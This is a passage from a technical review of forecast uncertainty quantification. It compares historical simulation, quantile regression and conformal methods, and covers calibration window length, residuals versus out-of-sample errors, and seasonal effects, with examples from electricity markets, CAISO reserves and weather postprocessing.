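Suppose the correlation is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day. At the 95% level, a day whose error exceeds the quantile is followed by another such day with probability 53%, compared with 5% if errors are independent. The correlations sum to 1, so 364 errors give as much information as 121 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.11σ to 0.19σ.

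The formula requires dependence to fade fairly quickly. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, also study long memory, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite and no effective sample size of this kind exists. Their bound on the estimation error depends on how fast the influence of a single shock fades. If that influence falls as the lag to the power −0.75, the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many past errors instead of four times as many.

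Forecasting several steps ahead also makes the errors dependent. Two ten-step errors from consecutive months share nine of their ten monthly shocks, so 81 such errors contain only about eight separate ten-month periods.

### Lee and Scholtes's simulations

Lee and Scholtes tested historical simulation with a short record by generating series of 120 observations from three known processes. A point-forecasting model used a moving window of 30 observations, which left 90 past errors for forecasts one step ahead and 81 for ten steps ahead. They repeated this for 1,000 series in each setting and checked every interval against 1,000 simulated outcomes.

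In the first set of experiments the model had the correct form, but the random shocks followed one of three distributions: normal, exponential (which is skewed), or a mixture in which 10% of shocks came from a separate cluster far above the rest. These are the results for the process in which each value keeps 85% of the previous one:

| Shocks | Steps ahead | Model's own formula | Normal curve fitted to past errors | Historical simulation | Quantiles of the series itself |
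|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 78.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Normal | 10 | 74.0% | 73.6% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| Exponential | 1 | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Exponential | 10 | 76.1% | 75.7% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Mixture | 1 | 89.7% | 88.0% | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Mixture | 10 | 77.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 74.0% |

The intervals should contain 80% of outcomes. One step ahead, historical simulation's coverage is within about three points of that for every shock distribution, while both methods that assume normality give intervals that are too wide when the shocks are skewed. With normal shocks, fitting a normal curve is slightly better than historical simulation, as expected from the standard errors above. On the other two processes, historical simulation covered 77% to 79% of outcomes one step ahead, similar to its coverage here, and 75% to 77% ten steps ahead, somewhat better than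 here.

Some of the shortfall arises because the interval runs from the 10th to the 82nd of 90 sorted errors, a range that would contain 79.1% of new errors if the errors were exchangeable. For ten steps ahead the corresponding figure is 78.0%, so most of that shortfall has other causes, probably the overlap between errors and the difficulty of fitting a model to 30 observations.

Coverage varied a lot between series around these averages. The standard errors that Lee and Scholtes report imply that one-step coverage for a single series had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points with normal shocks and 17 with the mixture. The mixture's 90% quantile is hard to estimate because it falls in the gap between the two clusters, where the density is close to zero. Having nine of the large shocks in the sample instead of eight moves the upper limit from below the second cluster to inside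 it.

The second set of experiments used normal shocks but the wrong forecasting model. Choosing the wrong model is easy with 120 observations. A standard selection criterion picked the right number of lags for 72% of series from one process and 53% from another, and a standard test failed to distinguish a mean-reverting series from a random walk about 70% of the time.

| True process | Forecasting model | Model's own formula, 1 and 10 steps | Historical simulation, 1 and 10 steps |
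|---|---|---|---|
| One lag | Three lags | 78.1%, 74.3% | 77.7%, 73.8% |
| Three lags | One lag | 78.5%, 78.0% | 78.1%, 76.4% |
| Mean-reverting | Random walk | 79.6%, 91.6% | 78.2%, 76.3% |
| Random walk | Mean-reverting | 78.3%, 67.5% | 77.5%, 71.2% |
| One lag and a lagged shock | Moving average | 78.1%, 74.4% | 82.9%, 75.2% |
| One lag and a lagged shock | Exponential smoothing | 79.2%, 89.0% | 78.6%, 77.8% |
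| One lag | One lag, plus a constant bias | 59.5%, 68.7% | 78.2%, 74.1% |

Historical simulation never performs much better when the model is only slightly wrong. Its advantage comes from avoiding the large failures, which are caused by a constant bias or by confusing a random walk with a mean-reverting series.

Lee and Scholtes conclude that the intervals are "fairly robust for sample sizes above 120" for forecasts up to ten steps ahead. The 120 includes the observations needed to fit the model, so the comparable figure for a published archive is 80 to 90 errors. This threshold applies mainly to the 80% intervals in these tables, which run from the 10% to the 90% quantile and leave about nine of 90 errors beyond each end. They found similar results for 95% intervals, with a smaller advantage over the formula, but with 90 errors, less than one would fall beyond the 99% quantile.

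### Long windows and short windows

If errors always had the same distribution, the best calibration window would be the whole archive. But forecasting models improve, wind farms open, and markets change, so old errors can be misleading. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the errors drift upwards by *g* GW a day. The average error in a window of *n* days is about *n*/2 days old, so the offset lags by *gn*/2. Adding the square of this lag to the squared standard error and minimising the total gives

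$$n^* = \left(\frac{2\,\tau(1-\tau)}{g^2\, p(Q_\tau)^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

For independent normal errors that drift by one standard deviation a year, the best window for historical simulation is 75 days at the median, 106 days at the 95% level and 155 days at the 99% level. Extreme quantiles need longer windows because their estimates are noisier. Quantile regression estimates have twice the variance on average, so they need windows about a quarter longer.

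Sudden changes are harder. Suppose the standard deviation of normal errors doubles overnight. The next table shows the situation 28 days later, ignoring sampling noise in the third column:

| Window | Share of errors from after the change | Chance that the outcome exceeds the 95% quantile forecast | Standard error in a stable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 days | 8% | 19% | 0.11σ |
| 182 days | 15% | 17% | 0.16σ |
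| 91 days | 31% | 13% | 0.22σ |
| 28 days | 100% | 5% | 0.40σ |

After four weeks, even the 91-day window has barely adapted. The 28-day window has adapted fully, but it is very noisy the rest of the time.

Window lengths vary and are often set by convention. Historical simulation in finance usually uses 250 or 1,000 days, according to *Modeling and evaluating conditional quantile dynamics in VaR forecasts* (2023). In electricity price forecasting, *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) notes that most studies choose the length arbitrarily. For point forecasts, it instead runs the model on 673 window lengths and combines the results. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) lets the user shorten the window but enforces a minimum effective sample size.

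Weighting recent errors more heavily involves the same trade-off, because it reduces the effective sample size. With a decay factor λ, the effective sample size of a long record is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). This is 199 errors for λ = 0.99 but only 39 for λ = 0.95, which is too few to estimate a 99% quantile.

### The 2021–22 energy price shock

European electricity prices rose sharply in late 2021 and became far more volatile, so the period is a good test of window length. In *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) tested several quantile models on 2020 and 2021, using many predictors, such as gas prices and the availability of nuclear plants. After September 2021, none of the models reached its target coverage, even though daily retraining on a moving window widened the intervals.

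Adding a conformal correction from held-out errors did not solve the problem at first, because the model behind those errors had been trained on older data. Dutot and colleagues then retrained the model just before each calibration day, so that the past errors came from models as up to date as the one making the new forecast. This restored the target coverage for the period before September 2021 and, for the linear model, considerably reduced the gap afterwards. Another method, which widens the intervals after each miss, brought coverage closer to the target but did not reach it. The models used training windows from 90 days to four years, but the published comparisons mostly cover the longest, so we can't tell from them which length worked best.

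Lipiecki and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, for Germany and Spain. Two of their benchmarks start from the same naive point forecast, the price a day or a week earlier, and assume normal errors. One estimates the standard deviation from 182 days. The other averages the distributions from windows of 28, 56, 91 and 182 days. The averaged forecast had the lower CRPS in every year and both markets, usually by about 2%. On the 20 most extreme percentiles, its advantage in Germany was 3% in the period before 2021, 10% in 2021 and 5% in 2022. In Spain it was 6%, 11% and 6%.

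The larger gain in 2021 is what we would expect if a half-year window lagged behind rising volatility, but it doesn't show that a short window alone would have been better. Averaging several normal distributions with different spreads also produces heavier tails, which suit electricity prices in any year. These benchmarks use normal errors, so the gain may differ in size for historical simulation, where a 28-day window has almost no information about extreme percentiles.

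*Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading* (2026) also provides evidence against very short windows. It restricted the past data from which it drew price scenarios, and a 28-day window worsened the CRPS in every specification. A 182-day window modestly improved historical simulation compared with the full record, but only in some configurations.

A long window supplies enough extreme errors to estimate the tail, and it can still respond to recent changes if past errors are rescaled to current volatility, as in filtered historical simulation. *A generic nonparametric value-at-risk estimator for high dimensions* (2026) tests this approach on 500 portfolios, using 1,260 days of returns scaled to volatility over the latest 14 days. Losses exceeded the 99% value at risk on 0.97% of days for the median portfolio, and the rate was between 0.73% and 1.30% for 95%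 of the portfolios.

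## Fitting residuals or real forecast errors

Someone who has the forecasting model can calculate errors for past periods without an archive of forecasts. Fitting the model to past data gives a fitted value for each period, and the outcome minus the fitted value is a residual. A residual is not a real forecast error, because the outcome helped determine the fitted value. Real forecast errors, also called out-of-sample errors, come from outcomes that were not used to fit the model.

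Suppose a forecaster predicts wind output by averaging the output on three past days: 18, 20 and 22 GW. The average is 20 GW, so the residuals are −2, 0 and +2 GW. To imitate real forecasts, the forecaster can leave out each day in turn and predict it from the other two. The predictions are 21, 20 and 19 GW, and the errors are −3, 0 and +3 GW. The residuals are a third smaller because the average includes the outcome it is compared with, which moves it closer to that outcome.

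### Why residuals tend to be too small

The same thing happens in any least-squares regression. If the model is correct, has *k* coefficients and uses *n* observations with noise variance σ², then on average

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{residual}) = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{new error}) \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

A model fits some of the noise in the past data, which makes its residuals smaller. This also makes its coefficients less accurate, which adds to the error of new forecasts. A monthly model with a separate effect for each calendar month might have 15 coefficients. The standard deviation of its residuals would then be about 5% smaller than that of its forecast errors with 312 months of data, and a third smaller with 40 months.

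Even a correct model would have this part of the problem. Chatfield considers it less important, except in short series, than choosing the wrong model or changes in the world after the model is fitted. Analysts also tend to try several models and keep the one that fits best, which makes the residuals even smaller. Chatfield cites an example in which neural networks were fitted to a series known as the airline data. The standard deviation of their forecast errors was about twice that of their residuals, and the ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks.

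*Sampling Distributions of Post‐Sample Forecasting Errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) compared fitting residuals with real forecast errors and found "quite large and somewhat variable" differences. The variability rules out a standard correction. Longer series help only partly. Gardner's nominal 95% intervals, which used fitted errors and a normal distribution, contained 57% of later outcomes when the model was fitted to fewer than 20 observations and 80% when it was fitted to more than 60. Non-normal errors and trends that changed direction after the fit explain some of the remaining gap.

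*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) makes the same case in conformal prediction. It warns that intervals based on fitting residuals typically cover too few outcomes, and instead uses the error in predicting each observation with a model fitted to the others.

The problem is worst for flexible models. *Robust Nonparametric Distribution Forecast with Backtest-Based Bootstrap and Adaptive Residual Selection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares residuals with backtest errors for four machine-learning models that forecast Amazon's daily sales of 76 products. A backtest repeatedly fits the model to early data and forecasts later data. For these models, the paper's additive method amounts to historical simulation on a selected set of backtest errors. Compared with residuals, the backtest errors reduced the gap between actual and nominal coverage, averaged over the nine deciles,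 by 32% for ridge regression (a linear model with shrunken coefficients), 56% for neural networks, 67% for support vector regression and 73% for random forests. Some of the improvement may come from selecting the most relevant errors. *TEFL* (2026), a paper on correcting forecasts with past errors, also treats residuals as reliable only for simple models that are not prone to overfitting.

### A test on 14,407 monthly series

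Zaborowski and colleagues tested whether residuals are still good enough for simple forecasting models. They used data from the M4 competition, a forecasting contest with 100,000 real series. They took the monthly series with at least 27 years of data, cut each to its last 324 months, and dropped four that had stayed constant for the final six years. The remaining 14,407 series cover economics, demography, industry and finance. The test period was the last 12 months of each series. They forecast every test month from 1 to 12 months ahead, which gave about 2.07 million evaluations per method.

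The point forecasts came from three standard models:

- Theta, which combines exponential smoothing with half the slope of a linear trend
- exponential smoothing, with software choosing among 15 versions for each series
- ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors

Each model also has a formula for the standard deviation of its forecast errors, which the software uses by default to produce a normal distribution. This default was the benchmark, and it seems to be a weak one. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested similar models on nine simulated processes, and the coverage of their 80% intervals missed the target by an average of 7 percentage points for ARIMA, 10 for exponential smoothing and 13 for Theta.

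Zaborowski and colleagues applied historical simulation, conformal prediction with absolute errors, quantile regression and GARCH (a model of changing volatility, here with normally distributed errors). They ran each method once on residuals and once on real one-month-ahead errors, which they collected by refitting the forecasting model every month from month 73 on.

#### From one month ahead to twelve

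Both versions learn from one-month-ahead errors, so their distributions have to be widened for longer horizons. Let *m* be the median forecast, *s<sub>h</sub>* the model's own standard deviation for forecasts *h* months ahead, and *s*<sub>res</sub> the standard deviation of the residuals. The rescaled quantile forecasts are

$$m + (\hat q_\tau - m)\,\frac{s_h}{s_{\text{res}}} \;\;\text{(residuals)}, \qquad m + (\hat q_\tau - m)\,\frac{s_h}{s_1} \;\;\text{(real errors)}$$

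The median stays the same, and the distance from the median to every other quantile grows by the same factor. For Theta, the standard deviation grows with the horizon according to

$$s_h = s_1 \sqrt{1 + (h-1)\,\alpha^2}$$

where α is the weight that exponential smoothing gives to the latest observation. With α = 0.5, the 12-month standard deviation is 1.94 times the one-month one. A 90% quantile that was 4 units above the median one month ahead is therefore 7.7 units above it 12 months ahead.

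Real errors need no rescaling one month ahead, since *s<sub>h</sub>*/*s*<sub>1</sub> is 1. Residuals need rescaling even at that horizon, because the formula replaces their spread with the model's estimate of the spread of real errors. Historical simulation with rescaled residuals therefore produces a distribution with the same standard deviation as the default normal distribution, and any improvement over that default must come from the shape of the residuals or from a shift in the centre.

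#### The gains over the default distributions

For each series and horizon, Zaborowski and colleagues divided the CRPS of a method by the CRPS of the default distribution. They then took the geometric mean over all series, so that halving the CRPS on one series and doubling it on another cancel out. The table shows the average reduction in CRPS over the 12 horizons:

| Method | Theta: residuals | Theta: real errors | Exponential smoothing: residuals | Exponential smoothing: real errors | ARIMA: residuals | ARIMA: real errors |
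|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.10% | 2.58% | 3.25% | 1.76% | 3.52% | 3.15% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.56% | 2.33% | 3.14% | 1.79% | 3.67% | 3.37% |
| Quantile regression | 4.59% | 3.48% | 0.52% | 2.30% | 4.53% | 3.91% |
| GARCH | 2.08% | 1.15% | 0.21% | 0.02% | 2.67% | 1.78% |

Every method improved on the default, and residuals gave better results than real errors in all of the 12 pairings except quantile regression with exponential smoothing. Quantile regression had the largest gains for Theta and ARIMA with either source of errors. For exponential smoothing, it was the best method with real errors, but with residuals it was far behind historical simulation.

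The advantage of residuals generally grew with the horizon. GARCH did best at short horizons, and some versions were worse than the default at long ones.

Average gains don't show how often a method helps, so Zaborowski and colleagues also ranked the methods on each series. Only historical simulation on residuals and quantile regression on real errors ranked significantly better than the default for all three models. For ARIMA, GARCH on residuals ranked as well as quantile regression on residuals, even though GARCH's average gain was much smaller. GARCH probably helped on many series but did badly on some others.

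### What limits the result

The result does not show that raw residuals have the right spread, because the rescaling replaced their original spread. The model's formula adjusts for the number of fitted parameters, which removes part of the usual objection to residuals. The results could have been worse with raw residuals.

The choice of score also matters. Suppose errors are normal and a forecaster has the right shape but underestimates the standard deviation:

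| Estimated standard deviation, as a share of the true one | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 0.06% |
| 80% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 59% | 8.1% |

An underestimate of 5%, as in the example with 15 coefficients and 312 months, hardly affects the CRPS. Even an underestimate of 20%, which almost doubles the share of outcomes outside the interval, raises it by only about 1%. Zaborowski and colleagues report the CRPS but not coverage, while Wang and colleagues focus on coverage, where the same fault is much easier to see. An operator who sizes reserve at the 5% quantile therefore can't conclude from the M4 results that residuals give the right risk of a shortfall.

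Another limitation, which Zaborowski and colleagues acknowledge, is that the calibration samples differ in size. For the one-month-ahead forecast of the first test month, there were 312 residuals but only 240 real errors, because the first 72 months had to go into fitting the first model. We can estimate how much this matters for historical simulation. At any value *x*, let *F* be the true probability of an error at or below *x*, and let *F̂* be the share of *n* independent past errors at or below it. The expected squared gap that enters the CRPS is

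$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat F - \mathbf{1}\{e_{\text{new}} \le x\})^2\big] = F(1-F) + \frac{F(1-F)}{n}$$

The first term is the score of the true distribution, so estimating the distribution from *n* errors raises the CRPS by a fraction 1/*n*. The increase is 0.32% with 312 errors and 0.42% with 240, a difference of 0.10 percentage points. Quantile regression estimates have twice the variance on average, so the difference for them is about 0.19 points. The observed advantage of residuals was 0.37 to 1.49 points for historical simulation, and 0.62 and 1.11 points for quantile regression on ARIMA and Theta. The missing pairs therefore seem to explain less than a third of the advantage, though they would matter more if the errors were strongly dependent.

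The earliest real errors also came from models fitted to only 72 months, while the model making the new forecast was fitted to at least 301. For a model with 15 coefficients, the regression formula implies that the standard deviation of the earliest errors would be about 7% too large for the current model. For this reason, Lee and Scholtes's theorem for out-of-sample errors requires a fixed-length fitting window.

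Zaborowski and colleagues also discarded the real errors from longer horizons and relied on the model's formula to widen the distributions for both versions. An archive of 12-month-ahead forecasts shows directly how large 12-month errors are, including those caused by trends that changed direction. We therefore cannot tell from their long-horizon results whether residuals would beat an archive of real forecasts with the same lead time.

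The evidence supports using rescaled residuals when the model is simple and the series is long. It does not extend to short series or to flexible machine-learning models, where residuals can be much smaller than real forecast errors.

### The exception for exponential smoothing

Zaborowski and colleagues do not explain why quantile regression on residuals did so poorly with exponential smoothing. Overfitting alone is unlikely to be the reason, because historical simulation did well with the same residuals. The rescaling may have counted the level of the series twice, but this is conjecture.

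Some versions of exponential smoothing have multiplicative errors, meaning that the noise is a percentage of the forecast (*Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook). The spread of the noise in the original units is therefore proportional to the forecast. The model's standard deviation *s<sub>h</sub>* then depends on the current level of the series, while *s*<sub>res</sub> is an average over the whole record.

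Suppose a series has grown steadily from 100 to 300, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5% of the level. The right standard deviation for the next month is 15, but over the whole record it is about 10.4. For residuals, the rescaling therefore multiplies the spread by 15/10.4, or 1.44. Historical simulation needs this correction because it pools errors from the whole record. Quantile regression already predicts a wider spread at higher forecasts, so the same correction makes its distribution too wide:

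| Method | Standard deviation before rescaling | Factor, one month ahead | Standard deviation after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, residuals | 10.4 | 1.44 | 15.0 |
| Quantile regression, residuals | 15.0 | 1.44 | 21.6 |
| Historical simulation, real errors | 10.4 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Quantile regression, real errors | 15.0 | 1 | 15.0 |

For simplicity, the table ignores the later start of the real errors. With real errors, the factor is *s<sub>h</sub>*/*s*<sub>1</sub>. Both standard deviations depend on the current level, so the level largely cancels out.

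This pattern matches the results for exponential smoothing. On average across horizons, historical simulation did better with residuals, while quantile regression did better with real errors at every horizon. The conjecture would also explain why quantile regression did so well with Theta and ARIMA, whose formulas do not make the spread proportional to the level. Repeating the test with only additive-error versions of exponential smoothing would check it. If the conjecture is right, quantile regression on residuals should do about as well with those versions as it does with Theta and ARIMA.

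### The cost of recreating past forecasts

Residuals are a free by-product of fitting the model once. Recreating real forecasts means refitting it for every month in the calibration sample, which is 240 times here. Zaborowski and colleagues timed both on 100 series, using a single processor thread:

| Step, per series | With residuals | With recreated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting with Theta | 8.4 milliseconds | 1.8 seconds |
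| Forecasting with exponential smoothing | 0.45 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Forecasting with ARIMA | 1.1 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Historical simulation or conformal prediction | 0.20 milliseconds | 0.16 milliseconds |
| GARCH | 2.2 milliseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |
| Quantile regression | 0.12 seconds | 0.10 seconds |

Recreating the forecasts makes the forecasting step 180 to 215 times slower. For ARIMA on all 14,407 series, one set of forecasts would take about four and a half hours with residuals and 33 days with recreated forecasts, although many processors could share the work. Postprocessing is slightly faster with real errors because there are fewer of them, but this saves little time by comparison. Quantile regression takes only about a tenth as long as a single ARIMA fit, but 14 times as long as a Theta forecast.

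Forecasters face a lot of extra work only once, when they add quantiles to a system that has not stored its past forecasts. After that, each new month adds one forecast and one outcome to the archive. People who use someone else's published forecasts usually have to use real forecast errors, since they cannot see the model's residuals.

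## Seasonality: errors whose spread changes with the hour and the season

Even a long archive of real forecast errors can mislead if the errors depend on the hour or season. A seasonal cycle in the quantity itself is harmless if the point forecast follows it. If demand and its point forecast are both 20 GW higher in winter, the errors look the same all year and historical simulation can safely pool them.

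A seasonal bias causes problems for historical simulation. Suppose the errors always have a standard deviation of 1 GW but average +1 GW in summer and −1 GW in winter. The 90% interval from historical simulation is then 39% wider than necessary in either season, and nearly all the misses are above it in summer and below it in winter. The spread of the errors can also vary by season, which is harder to notice.

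### A year with two seasons

Suppose the forecasts are unbiased and the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 GW on half the days and 3 GW on the other half. Historical simulation pools them. With plenty of data, its 90% interval extends *c* on either side of the forecast, where the average coverage over the two seasons is 90%:

$$\tfrac12\big[2\Phi(c) - 1\big] + \tfrac12\big[2\Phi(c/3) - 1\big] = 0.9$$

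Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The solution is about 3.85 GW.

| Days | Correct 90% interval (GW) | Pooled 90% interval (GW) | Coverage of the pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | ±1.64 | ±3.85 | 99.99% |
| Volatile | ±4.93 | ±3.85 | 80% |
| All | | ±3.85 | 90% |

The overall figure is exactly right even though the quantile is wrong on both calm and volatile days. An operator who relied on the 5% quantile would hold more than twice the necessary reserve on calm days and would be short on one volatile day in ten instead of one in twenty. The CRPS also shows little of this error, since it differs by only 6%, at 1.19 GW for the pooled distribution and 1.13 GW for the correct ones.

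The bike rentals that Cho and Matteson studied show the same pattern in real data. The 80% intervals from three foundation models contained between 78% and 82% of all outcomes, depending on the model and the horizon. But Cho and Matteson point out that rentals and forecast errors both peak in summer, so coverage rose and fell with the seasons and at times dropped below 60%.

### When the forecast follows the season

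Quantile regression can adjust its intervals for a seasonal spread if the season can be inferred from the forecast. If the forecast is 10 GW on every calm day and 30 GW on every volatile day, the 5% and 95% lines are 0.836*f* and 1.164*f*, and both seasons get the correct interval. But if forecasts have the same distribution in both seasons, they don't help distinguish the seasons, and quantile regression gives the same ±3.85 GW as historical simulation.

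Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and they are less favourable than one might expect. In the next table, some volatile days have a forecast of 10 GW, and equally many calm days have one of 30 GW:

| Share of days whose forecast matches the season | Coverage on calm days | Coverage on volatile days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 75% | 99.4% | 80.6% |
| 90% | 95.2% | 84.8% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

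A forecast that indicates the season correctly three times out of four barely improves seasonal coverage, because two effects nearly cancel out. The interval at 30 GW is wider than before and contains 87% of the outcomes on volatile days with that forecast. The interval at 10 GW is narrower and contains only 62% of the outcomes on volatile days with that lower forecast.

A forecast of 10 GW of solar power at noon could mean a clear day in December or an overcast one in June, and there is no reason for the errors to have the same spread in both cases.

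### Calibrating each hour separately

The daily cycle is the easiest to handle because every hour recurs the next day. Forecasters can therefore calibrate each hour separately, as Uniejewski and Ziel do for both historical simulation and quantile regression. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) does the same for German electricity prices. Each estimate uses a 24th of the available errors, but this loses less information if errors in neighbouring hours are correlated.

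Calibrating each hour separately does not remove the yearly cycle in the spread of the errors. In the German data, historical simulation produced intervals of nearly the same width from one day to the next, and only quantile regression produced wider intervals when the forecast was higher.

A Californian case suggests that hourly calibration can also reduce the advantage of quantile regression. The state's grid operator, CAISO, reserves capacity to cover errors in the forecast of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar power. Until February 2023, it used historical simulation calibrated by hour and type of day. It took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of errors from the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days. CAISO then switched to a quantile regression that uses curves instead of straight lines to predict the error quantiles from the load, wind and solar forecasts.

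*Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (Jeong, 2023), a report from CAISO's market monitoring department, compared the two methods on the same 180-day windows. From February to September 2023, errors in the 15-minute market stayed within each limit, upper and lower, 97% of the time with historical simulation and 96% with quantile regression. Quantile regression required about 9% less capacity on average, but only 2% less upward capacity during the evening peak.

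Part of the explanation is that both methods already accounted for the hour. Solar power is high at midday, and errors may be too, so a regression across the whole day could widen its intervals when the solar forecast is high. Jeong notes that a regression within a single hour cannot use this link. Historical simulation gets the same information from the hour of day.

Splitting the data this finely also leaves few extreme errors. Each weekday regression had about 514 quarter-hour observations, of which 13 lay beyond the 97.5% quantile. At weekends there were 205, with only five beyond it. These were not independent, since errors 15 minutes apart had a correlation of 0.78. In Jeong's replication, only about 20% of the coefficients in the final regression for the upper limit differed significantly from zero.

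The regressions for solar errors did better, with about 65% of their coefficients significant overall and over 90% in the morning and evening hours when solar output rises and falls quickly. Sunrise and sunset times shift considerably over 180 days, so the solar forecast for a fixed hour near either one closely follows the season, and the regression can use that seasonal information.

The same half-year window caused problems in summer, when load forecasts rose far above those in the sample. Jeong found that the regression then produced extremely large values. CAISO caps its requirements, but without the caps the regression's estimates over the eight months ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. Historical simulation can be wrong when the season changes, but it cannot produce such extreme estimates because its offsets stay within the range of past errors.

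### Solar power around sunrise

At night, both the solar forecast and the outcome are zero, so a method that pools all hours includes many perfect forecasts in its calibration sample. Calibrating each hour of the day separately solves this for noon and midnight, but not for an hour like 6 a.m., which is dark for part of the year.

Suppose that at 6 a.m. half the days are dark, with a forecast and an outcome of zero, and that the errors on the other half are normal with a standard deviation of 1 GW. Half of all the errors are then exactly zero. The 5% quantile of the pooled errors is the 10% quantile of the daylight errors, −1.28 GW instead of −1.64 GW, so a 90% interval contains only 80% of daylight outcomes. Every quantile between the 25% and 75% levels has an offset of zero. On dark days, historical simulation still adds 1.28 GW to the forecast at the 95% level, which gives solar power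 a chance of appearing before sunrise. (At low levels it gives negative output, a problem for the next section.)

Quantile regression handles the dark days correctly. So many points have a forecast and outcome of zero that the fitted line usually passes through zero at every quantile level. But this distorts the fit for the rest of the year unless the spread of the errors is proportional to the forecast. Suppose the daylight forecasts are 2 GW and 6 GW equally often, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 GW at both. The 95% line is then 1.44 times the forecast, and the outcome exceeds it on 19% of days at 2 GW and 0.4% of days at 6 GW, compared with a target of 5% at both.

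Uniejewski and Ziel do not build a distribution when the solar forecast is zero, because the strong seasonality of solar power can make the estimates inaccurate. This prevents absurd forecasts for dark hours, but the rule applies only to the day being forecast. Their formulas still take past errors from the whole window, so the daylight interval in the 6 a.m. example would remain too narrow. Removing the days with a zero forecast from the calibration sample as well corrects this. Only 182 of the 364 errors then remain, but the others contained no information about daylight errors, and both methods now give the correct ±1.64 GW.

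Uniejewski and Ziel use a related rule in their electricity price model. To avoid overfitting, they leave out the solar forecast as a predictor for any hour in which more than a quarter of the values in the calibration window are zero.

### Windows from the same season

A full-year window mixes errors from different seasons, and a short window adjusts late when the season changes. In the two-season example, suppose each season lasts 182 days and the change happens overnight. On the first volatile day, a 90-day window contains only calm errors, so its 90% interval is ±1.64 GW, which contains 42% of volatile outcomes. After 30 days, coverage is still only 70%.

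Unlike other sudden changes in volatility, a seasonal change has happened before, so errors from the same time last year can help. The next table compares four windows, again ignoring sampling noise:

| Calibration window | Errors in the window | Lowest coverage in the volatile season | Average coverage in the volatile season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 364 days | 364 | 80% | 80% |
| Last 90 days | 90 | 42% | 82% |
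| Last 45 days, plus the 45 days after the same date a year earlier | 90 | 80% | 88% |
| Last 40 days, plus 81 days around the same date in each of four earlier years | 364 | 78% | 88% |

Averaged over the volatile season, the short window is hardly better than the full year. Taking half of its errors from last year removes most of the lag without a larger sample. The last window does about as well and has four times as many errors, so it can estimate extreme quantiles more precisely. Both seasonal windows need more than a year of archived data, and they depend on the seasons starting at about the same time each year.

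CAISO has moved towards windows of this kind. *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)*, a CAISO presentation (Zhou, 2022), listed "less impact of seasonality" among the advantages of quantile regression over error percentiles. Jeong later reported that CAISO had calculated the errors incorrectly in the data it used to choose the model. CAISO's *Briefing on Mosaic Quantile Regression Analysis* (2024) still listed the model's performance during seasonal transitions as an open issue that needed a system change. Jeong recommended extending the sample beyond 180 days and adding seasonal controls for load.

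Steckel (2025), in *Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary*, tested the third window in the table, using 90 or 150 days in total, to set the caps on CAISO's reserve requirements. The caps come from the 1% and 99% quantiles of past errors, so they are a form of historical simulation. In two years of simulated requirements for seven areas, the seasonal sample gave steadier caps than a window of the most recent days, especially when the season changed. It also roughly halved the number of cases in which a cap held the requirement down and the actual error exceeded it. The recommended sample had 150 days, compared with 90 in the existing version, so its size may explain part of the improvement.

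The most thorough test comes from weather forecasting. In *Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) postprocessed temperature forecasts for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Their method assumes normally distributed errors and predicts the mean as a linear function of the point forecast. It predicts the spread from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Like quantile regression, it has to estimate intercepts and slopes that may change with the season.

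They compared four ways of training it:

- the last 40 days
- the last 40 days, with the fit limited to a small adjustment of the previous day's coefficients
- the last 40 days plus 81 days around the same date in earlier years, as in the last row of the table
- a single model, fitted to four years of data, whose coefficients vary smoothly over the year

The two methods that used several years of data improved the CRPS by a median of about 3% to 5% over the 40-day window. Limiting the daily adjustment helped only at some stations.

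The fitted coefficients show why. In Innsbruck, which is surrounded by mountains, they had a clear seasonal pattern, and the 40-day window followed it with large, erratic jumps. In Hamburg, the slope should have stayed close to 1 all year, but the 40-day window produced strong fluctuations with no clear seasonal pattern, so it was mostly fitting noise.

Old data can also mislead if the forecasting model has changed. In March 2016, the European weather centre that supplied the forecasts increased the resolution of its model, which altered the model's terrain heights. When the training data came from before the change, the methods using several years lost their advantage at the Alpine stations, but kept it in the plains and foothills. Lang and colleagues conclude that reducing the noise in the estimates usually matters more than adapting quickly. Their results show that seasonal data improve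 on a short window, but they did not test how much seasonal data improve on a full-year window without seasonal adjustment.

### Seasonal terms and seasonal scaling

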